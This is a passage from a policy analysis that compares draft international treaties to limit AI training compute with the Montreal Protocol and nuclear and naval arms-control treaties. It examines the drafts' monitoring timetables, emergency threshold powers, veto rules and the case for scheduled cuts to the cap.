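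Starting with the largest sites also suits what inspectors can do. These sites are the easiest to find and hold most of the chips, so authorities could monitor most of the world's AI computing within days, even though most clusters are small. Scher and colleagues compare this approach with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. But an owner of 500 chips who sees inspectors working through the largest sites has some time to hide the chips.

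The drafters need to reconcile the appendix's timetable with the main text. The 120-day deadline in Article V applies to every covered cluster. Under the appendix, owners should have reported their clusters by day 100, but the authorities have two years to bring the smallest ones under monitoring, so a state that followed the appendix would miss the Article V deadline and break the agreement.

The permitted amount of training is the same after two years as on the first day, and only the coverage grows, so none of this is a schedule of cuts.

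### Stages without dates

Scher and colleagues also describe how governments might work up to the agreement, in what they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips. In the second, they exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage, and the last two stages cover solving the safety problems and eventually building superintelligence.

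The stages have no dates, and the second stage doesn't specify how large a run countries would have to report. A government could stay in the first stage for ten years without breaking any commitment. The Montreal Protocol also began with a mild step, a freeze, but its original text already set the date for the 50% cut.

Miotti comes closer to promising lower limits. The 2023 treaty's opening summary says that its thresholds "will need to be lowered over time" as methods improve. The binding text recognises that dangerous AI will need fewer computing resources over time, but it doesn't require the parties to lower any limits at their yearly reviews. It also allows a future agency to lift the ban once it has compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

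### Who can change the limits

The drafts differ most from Montreal, and from each other, in how their numbers can change after the treaty takes effect.

| | Montreal Protocol | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Two-thirds of the parties voting, with a second test | The technical agency, unless a Council member vetoes the change | The parties review; a future agency adjusts |
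| Fastest change | Usually about a year | Immediate, for 30 days | No time limit given |
| Can one country block it? | No | Yes, if it is on the Executive Council | Unclear |
| Regular review | After scientific assessments | Every three years | Every year |

Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical agency can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that owners must declare and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval.

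The emergency power is much faster than anything in the ozone treaty. It has to be, because if methods improve threefold each year, waiting a year for a vote would loosen the cap threefold. But 30 days is short for two rival governments to agree on a technical question, and if one of them refuses, a developer waiting to start a large run is delayed by only a month. The text also has no rule on whether the agency's head could impose the same change again when the 30 days end. The drafters should settle this, because repeated use would make a temporary power permanent.

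Ordinary changes seem to need less approval than emergency ones. The agency can modify definitions and thresholds subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands if nobody objects, while an emergency change lapses unless the Council approves it. This makes some sense as a check on hasty decisions, but it would also encourage the agency to call a change routine whenever it could.

Members outside the Council have less influence than they would under the Montreal Protocol. They can recommend amendments and attend the review conferences, but the Council doesn't have to adopt their recommendations, and its amendments take effect when its own members agree. The other members are therefore bound by amendments they couldn't vote on. The Montreal Protocol can also bind parties against their will, but they can vote on the changes first.

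Miotti's draft is less specific. Its articles on yearly reviews contain no voting rule, and they leave adjusting the thresholds to an agency whose creation the parties only promise to negotiate in good faith. Until that agency exists, it isn't clear how a review could change the cap. The less formal plans name bodies that would revise the numbers, such as an expert panel or a safety board, but also lack a procedure for resolving disagreements between countries.

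### The treaties that the drafters cite

Scher and colleagues mention the Montreal Protocol once in their full text, to show that a government can make private companies comply with a treaty. Their evidence is that the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the protocol, and they don't cite the protocol's numbers. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't include Montreal among the four precedents they examine in detail, which are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of sensitive technology, and Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. Miotti draws on the same nuclear and chemical treaties.

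Scher and colleagues support numerical limits with three main examples from arms control. They argue that a number prevents disputes over what vaguer wording means.

The closest precedent for a training cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons each. Like the AI drafts, it limited the size of each event but not the total. The two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since nobody can predict the size of an explosion exactly. An AI treaty could allow a similar margin for honest errors in counting operations, especially if it treats unauthorised runs above the cap as attempts to build superintelligence.

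The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both individual ships and whole fleets. A new battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons, and each navy had a total, with 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, because navies had to scrap dozens of ships. Their training cap corresponds to the limit on each ship, but their draft has no compulsory equivalent of the limit on each fleet.

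START, signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, and each had to retire more than 4,000. The two countries were to reach the limit in three dated steps over seven years, which makes START a better precedent for a schedule than the draft's use of it suggests. Each step used fixed numbers instead of percentages of a baseline, so AI negotiators who wanted to phase in a limit on national stocks of chips could copy START without arguing about a baseline year.

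The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a cut-off date instead of a baseline. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967. Scher and colleagues would similarly let people keep using any AI model created before their agreement takes effect. They also borrow the treaty's review conferences, but would hold them every three years instead of every five because AI changes faster. That treaty has never been amended, so its reviews have had to adapt it by consensus, which is slow even for nuclear weapons, whose basic physics doesn't change.

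Scher and colleagues caution that precedents like these show that governments can adopt a measure but do not show that it will work.

### Whether a ban needs a schedule

Montreal's parties cut CFCs in steps because manufacturers needed time to find substitutes and because every tonne avoided helped. Neither reason applies to a ban on superintelligence. If a dangerous system takes 10^25 operations to train, cutting the largest permitted run from 5 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26, or even to 2.5 × 10^26, would not stop anyone from building it. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence even once, so it makes sense for their cap to apply in full from the start.

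For the same reason, a later timetable for developing countries would be dangerous. A company could move its training to a country whose limits had not yet started. The drafters offer benefits instead of a delay. Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and Miotti's draft would have the parties cooperate to share the benefits of safe AI. These benefits might not satisfy countries that had hoped to build their own AI industries, and neither draft specifies how much those countries would receive.

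A cap that started high and fell each year might be easier for governments and companies to accept. Companies could finish projects already under way, and governments could test their inspections before the strictest limits applied. But the largest and riskiest training runs would then come first, when inspectors had the least experience, and the models they produced would still exist after the cap tightened. Phasing in reporting and inspections before the ban, as MIRI's staged path does, is safer than phasing in the ban itself.

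The case for a schedule is stronger after the cap has taken effect. As training methods improve, a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the agreement from pressure to relax its limits. But it also lets either the United States or China block tighter limits, which has the same effect as relaxing them when methods are improving.

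The ozone treaty's 50% cut was to happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Disagreement therefore led to the stricter limit. An AI treaty could likewise lower its cap to a third each year unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it unchanged. Neither country could then keep the cap higher by refusing to vote.

Such a rule would be too strict if the ban on research worked and methods stopped improving. The agency's tests of newly trained models should then show no improvement, and the two governments could agree to skip that year's cut. The rule would be too weak if methods improved more than threefold a year, as most recent estimates suggest, though it would still be better than a fixed cap. The harder problem is that the limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall at the same rate, and inspectors already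 have little chance of finding clusters of 16.
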